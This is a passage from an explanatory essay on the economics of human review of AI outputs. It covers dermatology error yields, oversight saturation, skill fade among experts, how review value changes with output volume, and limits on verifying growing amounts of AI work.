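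Finding each of these cancers therefore took about 78 reviews, 20 appointments and nine biopsies. Whether that is too much depends on the harm from a late diagnosis. Three of the four were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and the other was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more often dangerous. With only four cases, the true yield could be anywhere from about one cancer in 30 reviews to one in 290. The count also includes only the AI errors that dermatologists caught, so it can't show whether better review would have found more.

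The third possibility is that review continues because a law or contract requires it, even though reviewers catch very few errors. At an error rate of 1% and a D of 5%, each review saves $1 and costs $4, while 95 of every 100 errors reach customers with a person's approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of failure "oversight saturation". It can go unnoticed for a long time before any error causes visible harm. People who rely on the approvals may also check less themselves, which would make the review worse than no review.

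An organisation that must keep reviewing can't save the $4, so the break-even error rate no longer matters. It should instead work out how much it would cost to raise detection. At an error rate of 1%, each extra percentage point of D is worth 20 cents per output.

Stopping review may also make it harder to start again, because people lose skills they do not use. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models experts who learn only by working through cases in which the AI fails, and whose skill fades when they leave cases to the AI. The share of cases they must work through to keep their skill constant is

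γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast they learn and γ is how fast they forget. Bauer's values for radiology include a failure rate of 10% and give a share of 92%. Reducing the failure rate to 1% would raise it to 99%.

This would make it very expensive to keep people ready to take over from a reliable system. But the result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's real failures. They could also practise on old cases or planted errors. Bauer cites a study in which the share of colonoscopies without AI where doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors started using AI in other colonoscopies. Other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall. If skill does fade this way, an organisation should count some of that loss when it decides whether to end review.

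### When volume grows

Better AI often comes with more output, so review as a whole can prevent larger losses even if each review catches fewer errors. When reviewers examine everything, review prevents losses of NqDL, where N is the volume of output. This total grows if N rises faster than qD falls. But the cost of review also grows with volume, so the net value of review grows only if N rises faster than qDL − c falls.

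The next table uses the formula in which D₀ falls as errors become rarer, and assumes that the organisation hires enough reviewers to keep their workload very light.

| Error rate | Outputs | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Losses prevented | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 107 | 93 | $213,000 | $173,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 120 | 180 | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 200 | 300 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

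When the error rate halves and volume triples, reviewers prevent slightly larger losses, but the net value of review falls by almost a third. Net value exceeds its original level only when volume grows more than 4.3-fold. More errors escape in both cases. In a similar example from Naito, detection stays constant, and tripling the volume while halving the error rate increases harmful approvals by half. Here D also falls, so escapes nearly double in the second row.

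Review may therefore become more valuable only because there are more errors to catch, so an increase in its value does not show that customers are safer.

The organisation in the table would need five times as many reviewers for five times as much output. Naito doubts that hiring can keep up for long. If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones a shortage by only about 2.6 years. Limiting how fast new work arrives has a more lasting effect.

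If a fixed team already has more outputs than it can usefully review, reviewing a random selection does not become more valuable as volume grows. Review can still become more valuable if the organisation can rank outputs well by risk, because a larger pool contains more outputs that are likely to be wrong. The review rate would then fall while the value of each review rose.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the share of AI work people can verify will eventually approach zero, because the supply of AI labour can grow without limit and human oversight can't. Even if that is right, the remaining review could still be valuable, but a rising share of the errors would be in work that nobody examined. AI checkers could examine more of that work, although the paper warns that a checker prone to the same kinds of mistake as the system it checks can make verification look adequate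 while more errors get through.
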